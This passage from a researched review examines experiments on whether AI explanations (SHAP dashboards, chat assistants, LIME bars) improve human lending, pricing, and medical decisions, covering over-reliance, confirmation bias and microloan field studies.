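| Advice only | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| Basic chat | 90% | 87% |
| Tailored chat | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 chat | 87% | 93% |

Even without explanations, people could barely tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The dashboard roughly doubled the odds of following a right recommendation and multiplied the odds of following a wrong one by about 2.4. The basic chat multiplied both odds by about 3. The explanations seem to have made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

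Pushing people to follow the AI more often can still raise their accuracy if the AI is accurate enough. If the AI had been right on 90% of the loans and people had responded the same way, the dashboard would have raised their accuracy from about 71% to 79%. But following every recommendation would have made them 90% accurate, so this gain would be a poor argument for building a dashboard.

Two of the three wrong recommendations were rejections, so much of the extra over-reliance probably led to wrong rejections, which usually cost a lender less than bad loans. The researchers didn't report results separately for the two kinds of mistake.

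### Understanding and stated trust

The researchers write in the abstract that chat produced better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their tests showed no significant difference in either. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023), a master's thesis on the first four groups, had also reported no significant difference.

The researchers also tried to measure understanding objectively by comparing the three facts each participant named with the facts that SHAP ranked highest. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other explanation groups. But the comparison measures whether people used the same facts as the AI, and someone can understand what the AI relied on and still think other facts matter more.

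On the questionnaire, people with the dashboard or either button-based chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its advice. They didn't rate it as significantly more reliable or competent, or report significantly more trust in it overall. The GPT-4 group over-relied on the AI the most, but its ratings tended to be lower than those of the other explanation groups. A lender who judged the four explanation screens by this questionnaire could easily have missed the one that led to the most over-reliance.

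Participants' general tendency to trust automated systems predicted their answers better than the screen they used did. This tendency correlated at 0.77 with their stated trust in this AI, but only at 0.22 with how often they followed the AI.

### Did people overestimate their understanding?

The researchers attribute the over-reliance to an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. Someone who has looked at several explanations of a recommendation may feel she knows how the AI works and conclude that it must be right. A fluent chat assistant could strengthen that feeling.

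People who found the explanations more useful, or who thought they had learned more from them about the important facts, were more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice. Both correlations were about 0.3. Naturally trusting people might both rate the explanations highly and follow wrong advice, but the published correlations suggest that this accounts for only a small part of the link. People may also have decided to follow the AI first and then described its explanations as useful.

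Participants whose reasons matched the AI's more closely were also more likely to give up a right answer, again with a correlation of about 0.3. This suggests that false understanding was not the problem, because if it were, real understanding should have protected them. These participants made more correct decisions overall, but that would be expected of anyone who moved closer to an AI that was right more often than they were.

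This account also doesn't easily explain the GPT-4 group, whose members should have felt especially well informed but didn't find the explanations significantly clearer or more useful than the other groups did. A more direct test would compare people's ratings of their own understanding with how well they then predict the AI's output for new applicants.

A simpler explanation is that all five methods describe how the AI reached its advice, and none offers independent evidence that the advice is right. SHAP bars for a wrong recommendation look much like those for a right one. Because the methods all describe the same AI, five of them pointing to Omar's missing credit history is no more evidence against him than one. People may still treat such agreement as extra evidence. In the used-car experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed the AI more when they saw that its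 assessments of the photos and of the technical details agreed, even though the researchers had made sure that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Seeing that the two assessments conflicted didn't change participants' decisions.

The GPT-4 chat may also have influenced participants by repeating the AI's advice, which they could have taken as a second opinion. They typed 1,946 messages, about three per loan, and some asked the assistant directly whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. This group also looked at a different mix of explanations from the other chat groups, so the way the assistant talked can't be the only difference between them.

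Tiredness could also have increased over-reliance. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes that explanations can impair decisions by demanding too much mental effort. In the loan experiment, over-reliance rose with each group's average time, from 43% at 22 minutes to 89% at 62 minutes. People in the chat groups had to open at least two explanations for every loan, and an underpaid participant on the ninth applicant might accept the AI's answer just to finish. But five group averages are weak evidence, and the slower groups also saw more material supporting the AI. Since each person saw the loans in random order, checking whether over-reliance grew towards the end would help separate the effect of tiredness from that of the extra material.

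The task also gave explanations little chance to prove useful, because they did not necessarily show visible signs of a mistake. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) proposes a better design, using a model with systematic errors that people can find and correct.

### Two small studies of stated trust

Two other 2025 loan simulations, both by Allen Daniel Sunny, seem more encouraging, but they measured what people said about the AI rather than how well they decided.

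In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, people whose explanation added context to the list of important facts reported more trust than people who saw only the list, but less than people who saw an interactive explanation. Only 15 people took part, and each saw one of four versions, so there were about four people per version. Trust averaged 1.24 points higher with interactive explanations than with none, but given the published averages and the spread of the ratings, the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 2 points.

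The paper describes its sample as large enough to detect a medium-sized effect. The researchers in the dashboard experiment calculated that they needed 244 people for that, with the same number of groups and a similar threshold. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.05 for the differences in trust, but its figures would give about 0.1 if each person contributed one average rating. The analysis may have counted each person's ratings of two AI systems separately. The paper also gives the number of loans as 5 in one place and 15 in another.

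Even a much larger study of this kind wouldn't show that explanations improved decisions, because a higher trust score can reflect misplaced trust. Each participant used a good AI that was right about 90% of the time and a bad one that was right about 65% of the time. One statement on the trust questionnaire was "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Anyone who agreed with that about the bad AI was mistaken, but their answer still raised the trust score.

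A useful explanation should widen the gap between people's trust in the good AI and their trust in the bad one. The paper doesn't report that gap for each kind of explanation. It reports that people were more accepting of the bad AI when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, which is worrying if the reasoning was poor. Although the software recorded every loan decision, the paper doesn't report how often people followed either AI or how many decisions they got right.

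In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) interviewed seven friends, neighbors and acquaintances after they had used a similar system. They played the applicant, not the lender, entering details such as their income and the amount they wanted, then learning whether the AI approved the loan. Trust here meant accepting a decision about oneself rather than relying on advice about somebody else.

The interviews are more useful for showing what confused people. One participant asked, "Is an accuracy score of 85% even good?" Another wondered what to make of an AI that was highly confident but gave a bad explanation. A third noticed that the AI approved an income of 30,000 but rejected one of 25,000. Sunny cites this remark in one place as an example of consistency building trust and in another as an example of inconsistency undermining it. Any system with a cut-off must treat some similar applicants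 differently, so neither reaction is much evidence of whether the system is good. Sunny warns against generalizing from the interviews.

The larger dashboard experiment shows why higher trust ratings are weak evidence of better decisions. People who reported more trust corrected somewhat more of their own mistakes, but they also changed more right answers to wrong ones. When a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, the correlation between reported trust and a correct final decision was only 0.03.

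### A similar pattern in medicine

The problem also occurs in medicine. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, describe an "AI Transparency Paradox" among 257 Chinese medical students, who chose between five treatments in each of 15 cases and then saw advice from GPT-4o. When the advice was right, explanations raised the average probability that students chose the correct treatment from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, explanations lowered that probability from 14.3% to 9.4%. The harm was greatest for students whose own first answer had been right, for whom the probability fell from 35.7% to 21.3%. Explanations still helped overall, by about 3 percentage points, because the advice was right 73% of the time. But Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found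 that misleading explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant gain. Experience may offer some protection. In a study of skin conditions by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), explanations from a language model made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, while experienced primary care physicians benefited either way. But when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion first.

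## How explanations change beliefs about borrowers and about the AI

In the dashboard experiment, people who could look into the AI's reasons followed its advice more. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) found the opposite in a simple lending game, where people who saw explanations followed the AI less. Their view of the AI's accuracy was about the same as other participants', but the explanations had changed their view of the borrowers.

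### A lending game with an AI adviser

Bauer and colleagues recruited 607 people through Prolific to play an investor. The investor and a borrower each start with 10 units of money. If the investor lends the 10 units, the researchers double them, so the borrower has 30. The borrower can then keep everything or repay 10 units, which the researchers also double.

| | Investor ends with | Borrower ends with |
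|---|---|---|
| Investor keeps the money | 10 | 10 |
| Investor lends, borrower repays | 20 | 20 |
| Investor lends, borrower keeps everything | 0 | 30 |

Investors gain 10 units if the borrower repays and lose 10 if the borrower defaults, so to maximize their average earnings they should lend whenever the chance of repayment is above 50%.

The borrowers were 50 people from an earlier study at a German university, who had already committed to repaying or not. Investors saw ten facts about each one, such as how competitive, patient and agreeable the person was and whether they had older siblings. Bauer and colleagues chose facts that people were unlikely to have strong opinions about.

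Participants first decided on ten borrowers without the AI. They then decided on 20 others with the AI's prediction of whether each would repay. For 301 participants, the prediction came with a LIME explanation, with green bars for facts that counted in the borrower's favor and red bars for facts that counted against. Finally, everyone decided on the first ten borrowers again, without the AI. Participants never learned whether any borrower repaid, so lasting changes in the explanation group must have come from the explanations rather than from experience with borrowers.

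### What the explanations changed

In *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, the online appendix to the experiment, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz estimate how strongly each borrower trait affected the decision to lend. A positive figure in the table means people preferred to lend to borrowers with more of the trait, and a figure further from zero means a stronger preference.

| Trait | What participants saw in the middle part | Alone, before | With the AI | Alone, after |
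|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Prediction only | −0.039 | −0.020 | −0.044 |
| Competitive | Prediction and explanation | −0.035 | −0.096 | −0.087 |
| Patient | Prediction only | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Patient | Prediction and explanation | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| Agreeable | Prediction only | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.097 |
| Agreeable | Prediction and explanation | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.078 |

At first, people gave the most weight to agreeableness, which hardly affected the AI's predictions. The AI relied mainly on competitiveness, which counted against a borrower, and patience, which counted in favor. People who saw explanations gave more weight to competitiveness and patience, and less to agreeableness, than people who saw only the prediction.

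Participants who saw explanations also gave about 27% less weight to the prediction itself. Participants could earn a bonus for guessing the AI's accuracy, and the average guess was 71.8% with explanations and 70.6% without, both close to the true figure of 69.3%. A loss of faith in the AI therefore doesn't explain why they gave its prediction less weight.

| Correct decisions | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
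|---|---|---|
| Alone, before | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| With the AI | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Alone, after | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The explanations made decisions worse, and the effect lasted after the AI was removed. While the AI was available, people who saw explanations refused 42.5% of the borrowers who would have repaid, compared with 35.4% for people who saw only the prediction. The published figures imply that both groups refused about 57% of the borrowers who would not have repaid, so the explanations led to more wrong rejections without reducing wrong approvals.

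Most of the harm came from very competitive borrowers whom the AI expected to repay. People who saw explanations refused to lend to them 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who didn't. They may have counted competitiveness twice, once through the AI's prediction and again because the explanation showed it with a long red bar. Green and Chen had hoped explanations would prevent this double counting.

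In the experiment, very competitive borrowers repaid almost as often as the others (77.4% of the time, compared with 79.8%). Only 19 of the 50 borrowers were very competitive, so a few unusual people could have had a large effect on the results.

The AI was also usually wrong when it predicted that a borrower would not repay, since nearly two-thirds of those borrowers did. About 80% of all borrowers repaid, so lending to everyone would have produced more correct decisions than following the AI. Participants would have decided better by overriding the AI's predictions of default, but the explanations led them to override its predictions of repayment.

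### Accepting the explanations that fit

Once they no longer had the AI, people still gave extra weight to competitiveness and patience but went back to favoring agreeable borrowers. Bauer and colleagues see this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits one's beliefs. Participants had been wary of competitive borrowers from the start and had slightly preferred patient ones. The explanations confirmed both of these views but contradicted their belief about agreeable borrowers.

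The game alone can't establish this. Competitiveness and patience had the longest bars, and people may find long bars easier to remember. The estimate for agreeableness is also imprecise, so its weight may have fallen somewhat without the experiment detecting it.

A second experiment tested the idea more directly, using apartment prices instead of loans. In it, 153 German real-estate experts, with an average of almost 14 years in the industry, estimated how much an apartment's location, a balcony and the local share of Green Party voters each raised or lowered the price per square meter. They then priced eight apartments, either without help, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and its SHAP values. Afterwards they estimated the three effects again.

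Experts who saw SHAP values changed their estimates by an average of €299, compared with about €165 in each of the other groups. They moved further towards explanations that matched their own beliefs about whether a fact raised or lowered the price. When they had been confident in a belief, each extra €100 in the SHAP value shifted their later estimate by about €45 if the SHAP value and the belief matched in direction, and only €15 if they didn't. When they had been less sure, the figures were about €45 and €34, a difference that could be due to chance.

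Bauer and colleagues' argument that a rational person would treat explanations the same way whether or not they fit the person's beliefs seems too strict. An expert with good reason to think that balconies raise prices should become more doubtful about both that belief and the explanation if the explanation shows balconies lowering prices. But even if the experts were being reasonable, the result is discouraging for a lender that hopes explanations will correct its employees' mistakes, because the beliefs employees hold most firmly may be the hardest to change.

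The experts also applied what they had learned from the explanations to a city where it might not hold. The explanations covered Frankfurt and Cologne, where a high share of Green voters was associated with higher predicted prices. The experts then priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different housing market. For a district with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations estimated €3,140 per square meter on average, compared with €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. For a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. A loan officer who learns from an AI for car loans that short employment is a bad sign could similarly apply that lesson to mortgages.

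### Explanations that make people doubt themselves

An explanation can also change how good people think they are at the task. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, including Bauer and Hinz, tested this with professionals in *Knowing (Not) to Know* (2025). In the first of two experiments, 149 German real-estate agents each estimated the asking prices of four apartments. In the second, finance and insurance workers predicted whether 30 past LendingClub borrowers had repaid. Neither experiment involved a decision to lend.

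For each case, participants chose whether to make the prediction themselves or hand it to an AI. They chose without seeing the AI's prediction, and they couldn't take the case back. Before starting, a randomly selected group saw SHAP charts of how each fact affected the AI's predictions in general, along with three worked examples.

| | Apartments, no explanation | Apartments, with explanation | Loans, no explanation | Loans, with explanation |
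|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far people overestimated their own accuracy | 43.3 points | 29.3 points | 11.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Belief about the AI's accuracy | 63.8% | 68.7% | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Share of cases given to the AI | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |

In both experiments, explanations made people less overconfident and more willing to use the AI, but did not significantly change how accurate they thought it was. The real-estate agents who saw no explanation expected to get 54% of prices right to within 10%, but got 11%. Those who saw one expected 44% and got 14%.

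The agents' stated trust in the AI rose by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Von Zahn and colleagues estimate that this accounted for about a third of the increase in handovers. The rise in trust didn't explain why the agents got better at choosing which apartments to hand over.

Results improved with explanations in both experiments. The average error on apartment prices, counting both the agents' own estimates and the AI's, fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. But the AI alone had an average error of €114,000, so the agents would have done even better by giving it every apartment.

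Accuracy on the loans rose from 63.2% to 66.0%. The gain was barely statistically significant, and its true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 5.5 points. If the gain is real, most of it must have come from people choosing better which loans to hand to the AI. People predicted about 57% of loans correctly on their own and the AI predicted less than 70% correctly, so handing it another 5.6% of the loans at random would have added less than 1 point.

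Even so, participants had only a vague idea of which loans they would get wrong. Von Zahn and colleagues had tested the loans on other people beforehand and divided them into easy ones, which people got right 80.5% of the time, and hard ones, which they got right 46.2% of the time. Without explanations, participants were 69.8% confident on easy loans and 67.5% confident on hard ones. With explanations, they were 66.2% confident on easy loans and 61.0% confident on hard ones. The gap in confidence more than doubled, but only to about 5 points, compared with a 34-point gap in accuracy. The explanations also made people underestimate themselves even more on easy loans.

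Confidence fell mainly among people who thought the AI's approach to loans differed from their own. This is compatible with the lending game, where explanations that contradicted people's beliefs had less lasting effect, because a person can keep an opinion but become less sure of it. The evidence for this difference in confidence is weaker than for the main result, because people who saw little similarity to the AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

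Explanations made people rely on the AI less in the lending game but more in *Knowing (Not) to Know*. The reason may be that people in the lending game saw a prediction together with its explanation, so a single red bar could lead them to override it, whereas people in *Knowing (Not) to Know* saw only the AI's general approach and had no prediction to override. This suggests that lenders could teach staff how a model works in general instead of showing them reasons beside every score, but neither experiment compared the two approaches. In the pilot by Jakubik and colleagues, people who saw both a recommendation and the general importance of each fact did no better than those who saw only the recommendation.

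### Reading too much into a chart

People may also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this with an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people with no machine learning training, then tested 316 people online.

In the online study, some participants saw SHAP bars, which show how much each fact about an applicant, such as income, contributed to the current score. Others saw curves of how the score would change if one fact changed and everything else stayed the same. Neither chart gives the information shown in the other.

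Participants answered ten questions about two applicants. Six of the questions could not be answered from the chart they had seen, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| What participants saw | Right on answerable questions | Recognized unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP bars | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Curves | About 76% | 16.4% |

In the interviews, one person saw that three facts had lowered the score and concluded that the applicant needed to increase those values. All nine people judged each fact's importance by the size or shape of the curves. They also assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to others, much as the real-estate experts did when they priced the Chemnitz apartment.

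Showing interviewees several kinds of explanation together didn't solve the problem, because they often kept their favorite interpretation and used the other charts to confirm it. In the online study, it helped to practice with a chat assistant that pointed out when a chart couldn't answer a question and then showed an explanation that could. When participants later took the test without the assistant, the share of unanswerable questions they recognized rose to 65.7% for bars and 60.6% for curves. The assistant may have partly taught them that "cannot tell" was an acceptable answer, but they also did better on the answerable questions, so they weren't just choosing "cannot tell" more often on every question.

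Xuan and colleagues measured understanding, not reliance, and their participants judged the charts as ordinary people rather than loan officers. Still, the mistakes could easily affect a lending decision. An officer who sees that a large loan added 9 points to an applicant's risk might offer half the amount because they assume, without good reason, that this will lower the risk by several points.

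### Three beliefs behind one decision

An explanation can change what a loan officer believes about the borrower, the AI's accuracy, and her own accuracy. Any of these changes can lead her to follow a score she would otherwise have overridden.

Suppose Lena works for a lender that breaks even on loans with a 20% default risk. She thinks an applicant has a 30% risk, while the AI's score is 14%. If she trusts herself and the AI equally, she averages the two estimates, gets 22% and rejects the applicant. The table shows what could happen if she also sees an explanation.

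| What the explanation changes | Lena's own estimate | Weight on the AI's score | Combined risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 1/2 | 22% | Reject |
| Her view of the borrower: she notices a steady income she had overlooked | 24% | 1/2 | 19% | Approve |
| Her view of the AI: its reasons look sensible, so she trusts it twice as much | 30% | 2/3 | 19.3% | Approve |
| Her view of herself: the AI relies on facts she usually ignores, so she trusts herself half as much | 30% | 2/3 | 19.3% | Approve |

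Lena makes the same decision in the last three rows, but the effects on other loans differ. If she has only noticed this applicant's income, she may treat the next applicant as before. If she trusts the AI more, she will also follow it more on loans where it is wrong. If she trusts herself less, she may also ask a colleague for help on files the AI never scores.

These changes in belief can also be mistaken in different ways. Steady income may matter less than Lena now thinks, and the AI's score may be wrong even if its reasons look sensible. Doubting herself helps if she was overconfident, but it could make her give up a correct judgment if she had information about the borrower that the AI lacked.

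Asking Lena how often the AI is right would detect only a change in her view of the AI. In both the lending game and *Knowing (Not) to Know*, people's views of the AI hardly changed, but their behavior did. To detect changes in how she sees her own accuracy and the borrowers, a researcher would also have to ask how often she expects to be right, and have her judge similar borrowers without the AI before and after she sees the explanations.

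## Explanations given to professional microloan evaluators

Most people who saw explanations in the experiments so far had little lending experience and were judging past loans or playing a game. Two field experiments tested explanations on professionals who evaluate applications for microloans (small loans without collateral). The explanations helped when evaluators had a lot of information about each applicant, but seem to have done harm when they had little.

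### Two papers, perhaps one set of data

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) worked with a large Asian microloan company and varied how much evaluators knew about each applicant, whether they worked with an AI, and whether they saw an explanation of its output. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) compared limited and rich information, each with and without the reasons behind the AI's recommendation.

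The two papers share two authors, a research grant and most of their design, so they may draw on the same evaluators and applications. Neither the abstracts nor Wang and colleagues' citation of Lu and Zhang's paper settles whether they do. Until someone confirms that the data are separate, it is safer to treat the papers as two analyses of the same data and not to count a finding that appears in both as a replication.

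### Twelve facts or about seventy

According to *Better together*, a W. P. Carey News article from the business school where Lu works, evaluators with limited information saw 12 facts that lenders commonly use. These included the applicant's income, the size of the loan relative to income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. Evaluators with rich information saw about 60 more. Some came from shopping records, such as purchases of alcohol, tobacco and game cards. Others came from the applicant's phone, such as how often its location matched a cinema, mall, hospital or school.

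| Who made the decisions | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | Almost 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, with rich information | 10.6% |
| AI alone, with rich information | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with rich information, the AI and its explanations | 3.1% |

These rates come from the article. Lu and Zhang's abstract confirms that evaluators with rich information and explanations had significantly fewer defaults than the AI alone, but it gives no rates. The article misstates the drop from 10.6% to 3.1% as 7.3%, when it is 7.5 percentage points. It also attributes a "2.5% drop" to explanations, compared with evaluators who had only the 12 facts, but doesn't make clear whether this means 2.5 percentage points or 2.5% of those evaluators' default rate. The figures show roughly how large the effects were, but they aren't reliable enough for precise calculations.

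Most of the 7.5-point drop in the default rate probably came from the AI rather than its explanations. The AI alone had a default rate 5.4 points lower than evaluators alone. Adding evaluators who saw explanations lowered it by another 2.1 points, or 21 defaults per 1,000 loans.

The best test of the explanations would compare evaluators who had rich information and the AI's output with evaluators who also saw its explanations, but the article gives no default rate for the first group. Lu and Zhang report that evaluators did not improve on the AI when they had rich information without explanations, or explanations without rich information. If evaluators with rich information but no explanations did about as well as the AI, the explanations lowered the default rate by about 2 points, or by more if those evaluators did worse than the AI.

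The 12.8% figure warrants more caution than the others because it dates from before the company introduced AI. Applicants or economic conditions may have changed since then, so the 2.2-point difference from evaluators with rich information may not be due to the extra facts alone.

Lenders can also lower their default rate by approving fewer people, which can mean turning down profitable loans. Suppose one group of evaluators approves 400 of 1,000 applicants and 12 default, while another approves 500 and 25 default. The second group's default rate is higher, at 5% rather than 3%, but its extra 100 loans include only 13 defaults, so together they would be profitable for a lender that breaks even at a default rate of 20%. Lu and Zhang also report that predictions became more accurate, which makes it less likely that evaluators had simply become stricter.

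### Getting evaluators to think again

Lu and Zhang use dual-process theories of reasoning to explain why the combination worked. These theories distinguish quick, intuitive judgment from slow, deliberate analysis, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 and System 2. Lu and Zhang expected evaluators to think more deliberately when a task was difficult and when they had a good example to learn from. The 70 facts made the task difficult, and the AI's explanation served as the example.

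They call the result active rethinking. An evaluator sees that the AI relied on a fact she had overlooked, and connects it with other facts that could correct the AI's mistake. For example, an explanation might show that a sharp fall in phone use raised an applicant's risk score. The evaluator, who hadn't noticed the fall, looks into it and sees from the location records that the applicant spent most of that month at a hospital and has since gone back to work. The AI may have learned that falling phone use usually means higher risk, but had too few similar cases in its training data to learn this exception.

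In this example, the explanation is useful despite its poor reasoning because it shows the evaluator where to look. Participants in Bauer and colleagues' lending game also paid more attention to the facts in the explanation, but their decisions got worse. They had only ten facts about each borrower, mostly personality traits, so they had little to check the AI's reasons against.

Lu and Zhang infer rethinking from a three-step statistical analysis of the evaluators' decisions. This makes rethinking a plausible account, but others may fit too. For example, evaluators might have taken more care because the new screen was unfamiliar, in which case the benefit would fade as they got used to it.

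If deliberate thinking is what matters, lenders may be able to encourage it without explanations. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's online summary of his research, describes two more microlending experiments, conducted with Ware, Raghu and Shao. In one, evaluators made more accurate decisions when the researchers guided them to consider the applicant's perspective and circumstances. In the other, reminding evaluators that they, rather than the AI, had primary authority led them to think more deeply and use its recommendations more discerningly. Lu reports that this reminder did not make decisions worse, but he does not claim that it improved them. As Lu describes them, neither experiment compared its prompt with an explanation.

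Lu told W. P. Carey News that evaluators who saw explanations also tended to reduce the AI's gender bias when they reconsidered a case. The AI relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, so it treated men and women differently even when gaming was the only difference between two applicants. The article does not make clear whether gaming counted for or against an applicant, and therefore which sex the AI favored.

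The direction of the AI's gender bias matters because human evaluators are also biased. In another microlending study, Lu and three colleagues found that evaluators favored women. If the AI in this experiment favored men, the two biases may have partly cancelled out, and the gap could have narrowed without anyone spotting the problem with gaming. If the AI also favored women, evaluators must have corrected for its bias despite sharing it, which would be much stronger evidence of rethinking.

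### Why explanations backfired with limited information

In Wang and colleagues' two-stage study, evaluators made a first decision, then saw the AI's recommendation with or without its reasons. The researchers counted both correct approvals and correct rejections, and called the improvement in final decisions from working with the AI "decision augmentation."

According to Lu's online summary, showing the AI's reasons reduced this gain when information was limited and increased it when information was rich. The published paper's abstract reports only that the gain varied between the four situations. Neither gives the size of the difference, so it could be small or large enough to give lenders a reason to hide the explanations.

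The finding makes sense if an explanation is mainly useful for directing attention. An evaluator can easily read all 12 facts herself. If the AI recommends rejection because the loan is large relative to income, she has probably noticed that already, so the explanation gives her nothing new to investigate. But she might still find the reason persuasive and give up a correct objection, or dislike it and override a correct recommendation. The AI has learned how to weigh those 12 facts from many more loans than she has seen, so if she overrides it because she would weigh them differently, her decisions are likely to be worse on average.

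An evaluator with 70 facts can't look at everything. Going from 12 facts to 70 raises the number of possible pairs from 66 to 2,415, so an evaluator searching on her own would usually miss a telling combination, like the fall in phone use and the hospital visits. An explanation that picks out a few important facts makes the search manageable, and she has many other facts to check those few against.

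This may help explain the disappointing results of earlier experiments. Participants saw six facts about each applicant in the pilot by Jakubik and colleagues, seven in Green and Chen's experiment, ten in the lending game, and eleven in both Cau and Spano's experiment and the dashboard experiment. By the microloan company's standards, all these participants had limited information, so explanations may have had little chance to help them. But almost none of them were professionals, and it is hard to know whether that or the limited information mattered more.

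The number of facts may also matter less than whether they are informative. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers in Zhejiang improved most on the AI when they had soft information, much of which came from interviews rather than a longer data file. Some kinds of information are also becoming less useful. In another experiment described in Lu's summary, 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 microloan applications, some written with the help of language models. When 15–30% of applicants used such help, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers, with no change in defaults. When 60–75% used it, the applications sounded so alike that evaluators put in less effort and became more reluctant to approve, and their decisions got worse.

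A lender with only ordinary credit data should therefore not expect explanations to produce the 3.1% default rate. Lu advised managers in that position to consider whether to spend money on a better AI or more data, and said that encouraging staff to work with the AI is not always worthwhile.

### When an explanation doesn't add up

Wang and colleagues found that evaluators were better at judging when to override the AI if its output showed what the researchers call algorithm self-contradiction. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu describes this as a case where the factors the model highlights appear inconsistent with each other.

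Suppose the AI recommends rejecting an applicant named Mei. The explanation lists the three facts that mattered most: she has a good income, she has repaid four earlier microloans, and she spends a lot on game cards. The first two lowered her risk score and only the third raised it. An evaluator who sees two strong reasons to approve next to a recommendation to reject has good reason to look more closely. An evaluator who saw only "reject" couldn't tell that this recommendation was more doubtful than the last one.

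An explanation can seem to contradict the AI's score even when the AI has made no mistake, because the screen shows only three of the 70 facts behind the score. Suppose the average risk is 12%, Mei's income lowers it by 4 points, her earlier loans lower it by 3, and the game cards raise it by 2. Those three facts alone would put her risk at 7%. But if the other 67 facts add an average of a quarter of a point each, her score is about 24%, and a lender with a cut-off of 20% should reject her.

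Some apparent contradictions may come from errors in the explanation rather than in the prediction. A language model that describes a favorable fact as unfavorable, as GPT-4o-mini did with checking accounts, could make a sound recommendation look inconsistent. Evaluators who had learned to override recommendations when they saw a contradiction would then reject good advice.

Still, there is good reason to expect contradictions to help evaluators judge whether the AI is right. When some facts about an applicant suggest repayment and others suggest default, the score is more likely to fall near the cut-off, where a small error can change the recommendation. The applicant may also be unusual, leaving the AI with few similar cases to learn from. Contradictions are therefore more useful than most of the explanations in earlier experiments, because they vary from loan to loan and are somewhat related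 to whether the AI is right.

If that is the reason, a lender might get the same benefit from a warning that a case is uncertain. Cau and Spano's participants saw a confidence figure that could have served as this warning, but it was misleading in their sample of loans. A direct test would show some evaluators only a warning on contradictory cases and show others the full explanation. If both groups were equally good at choosing which recommendations to override, the details of the explanation would add no benefit.

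### As many overrides, but better ones

Seeing the AI's reasons did not make evaluators disagree with it much more often, but Lu says that it made their overrides "more selective and more effective". In the example of 100 loans, an explanation likewise helped Ben get more decisions right, though he followed the AI as often as before. In the dashboard experiment, by contrast, explanations greatly changed how much people relied on the AI but barely changed their accuracy.

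Wang and colleagues found a nonlinear relationship between disagreement with the AI and the value of collaboration, and Lu says that too much disagreement made decisions worse. When the AI is accurate, careless overrides mostly replace right decisions with wrong ones, as Carla's did in the same example. An evaluator who never overrides the AI adds nothing, so the best override rate is somewhere between these extremes and depends on how well she can spot the AI's mistakes.

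The more evaluators differed from the AI in how they made decisions, the more often they disagreed with it, but these differences did not by themselves make the collaboration more valuable. A lender therefore can't assume that an evaluator with a different approach will catch more of the AI's errors, because she may just as easily override it when it is right.

When asked how the researchers encouraged disagreement with the AI, Lu mentions only that they varied whether evaluators could see its reasons, although ASU News says loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" its recommendations. The results are therefore not evidence that telling staff to be more skeptical would help, and the harm from excessive disagreement suggests that it could backfire. Lu recommends drawing attention to signs of a possible mistake, setting rules for when staff may override the AI, and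 regularly reviewing how overrides affect each kind of error.

Collaboration reduced wrong rejections and, according to Lu, did not significantly increase wrong approvals. Fewer wrong rejections help creditworthy applicants, but a default usually costs a lender more than a lost customer, so even a rise in wrong approvals too small for the experiment to detect could cancel the lender's gain.

Evaluators made a first decision before they saw the AI's output, so they already had a view to compare with its reasons. That may have made contradictions easier to notice. An evaluator who sees the recommendation and its explanation from the start might instead search the file for facts that support them. The experiment doesn't show whether explanations would lead to the same well-aimed overrides if evaluators saw them before making any decision.

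### Where the two papers seem to disagree

Lu and Zhang found that evaluators improved on the AI only when they had both rich information and explanations. But Wang and colleagues found that evaluators working with the AI did better than either alone. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarizes their paper in the same journal, adds that this was true in all four situations.

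This could be because Lu and Zhang mainly measured the default rate, while Wang and colleagues counted correct approvals and correct rejections. Suppose the AI would approve 400 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 would default, a rate of 5%. Evaluators also approve 30 people the AI would have rejected, and 29 of them repay. The default rate barely changes, to 21 out of 430, or 4.9%, but the evaluators have made 29 decisions better and one worse. Their improvement would show up in a count of correct decisions but hardly at all in the default rate.

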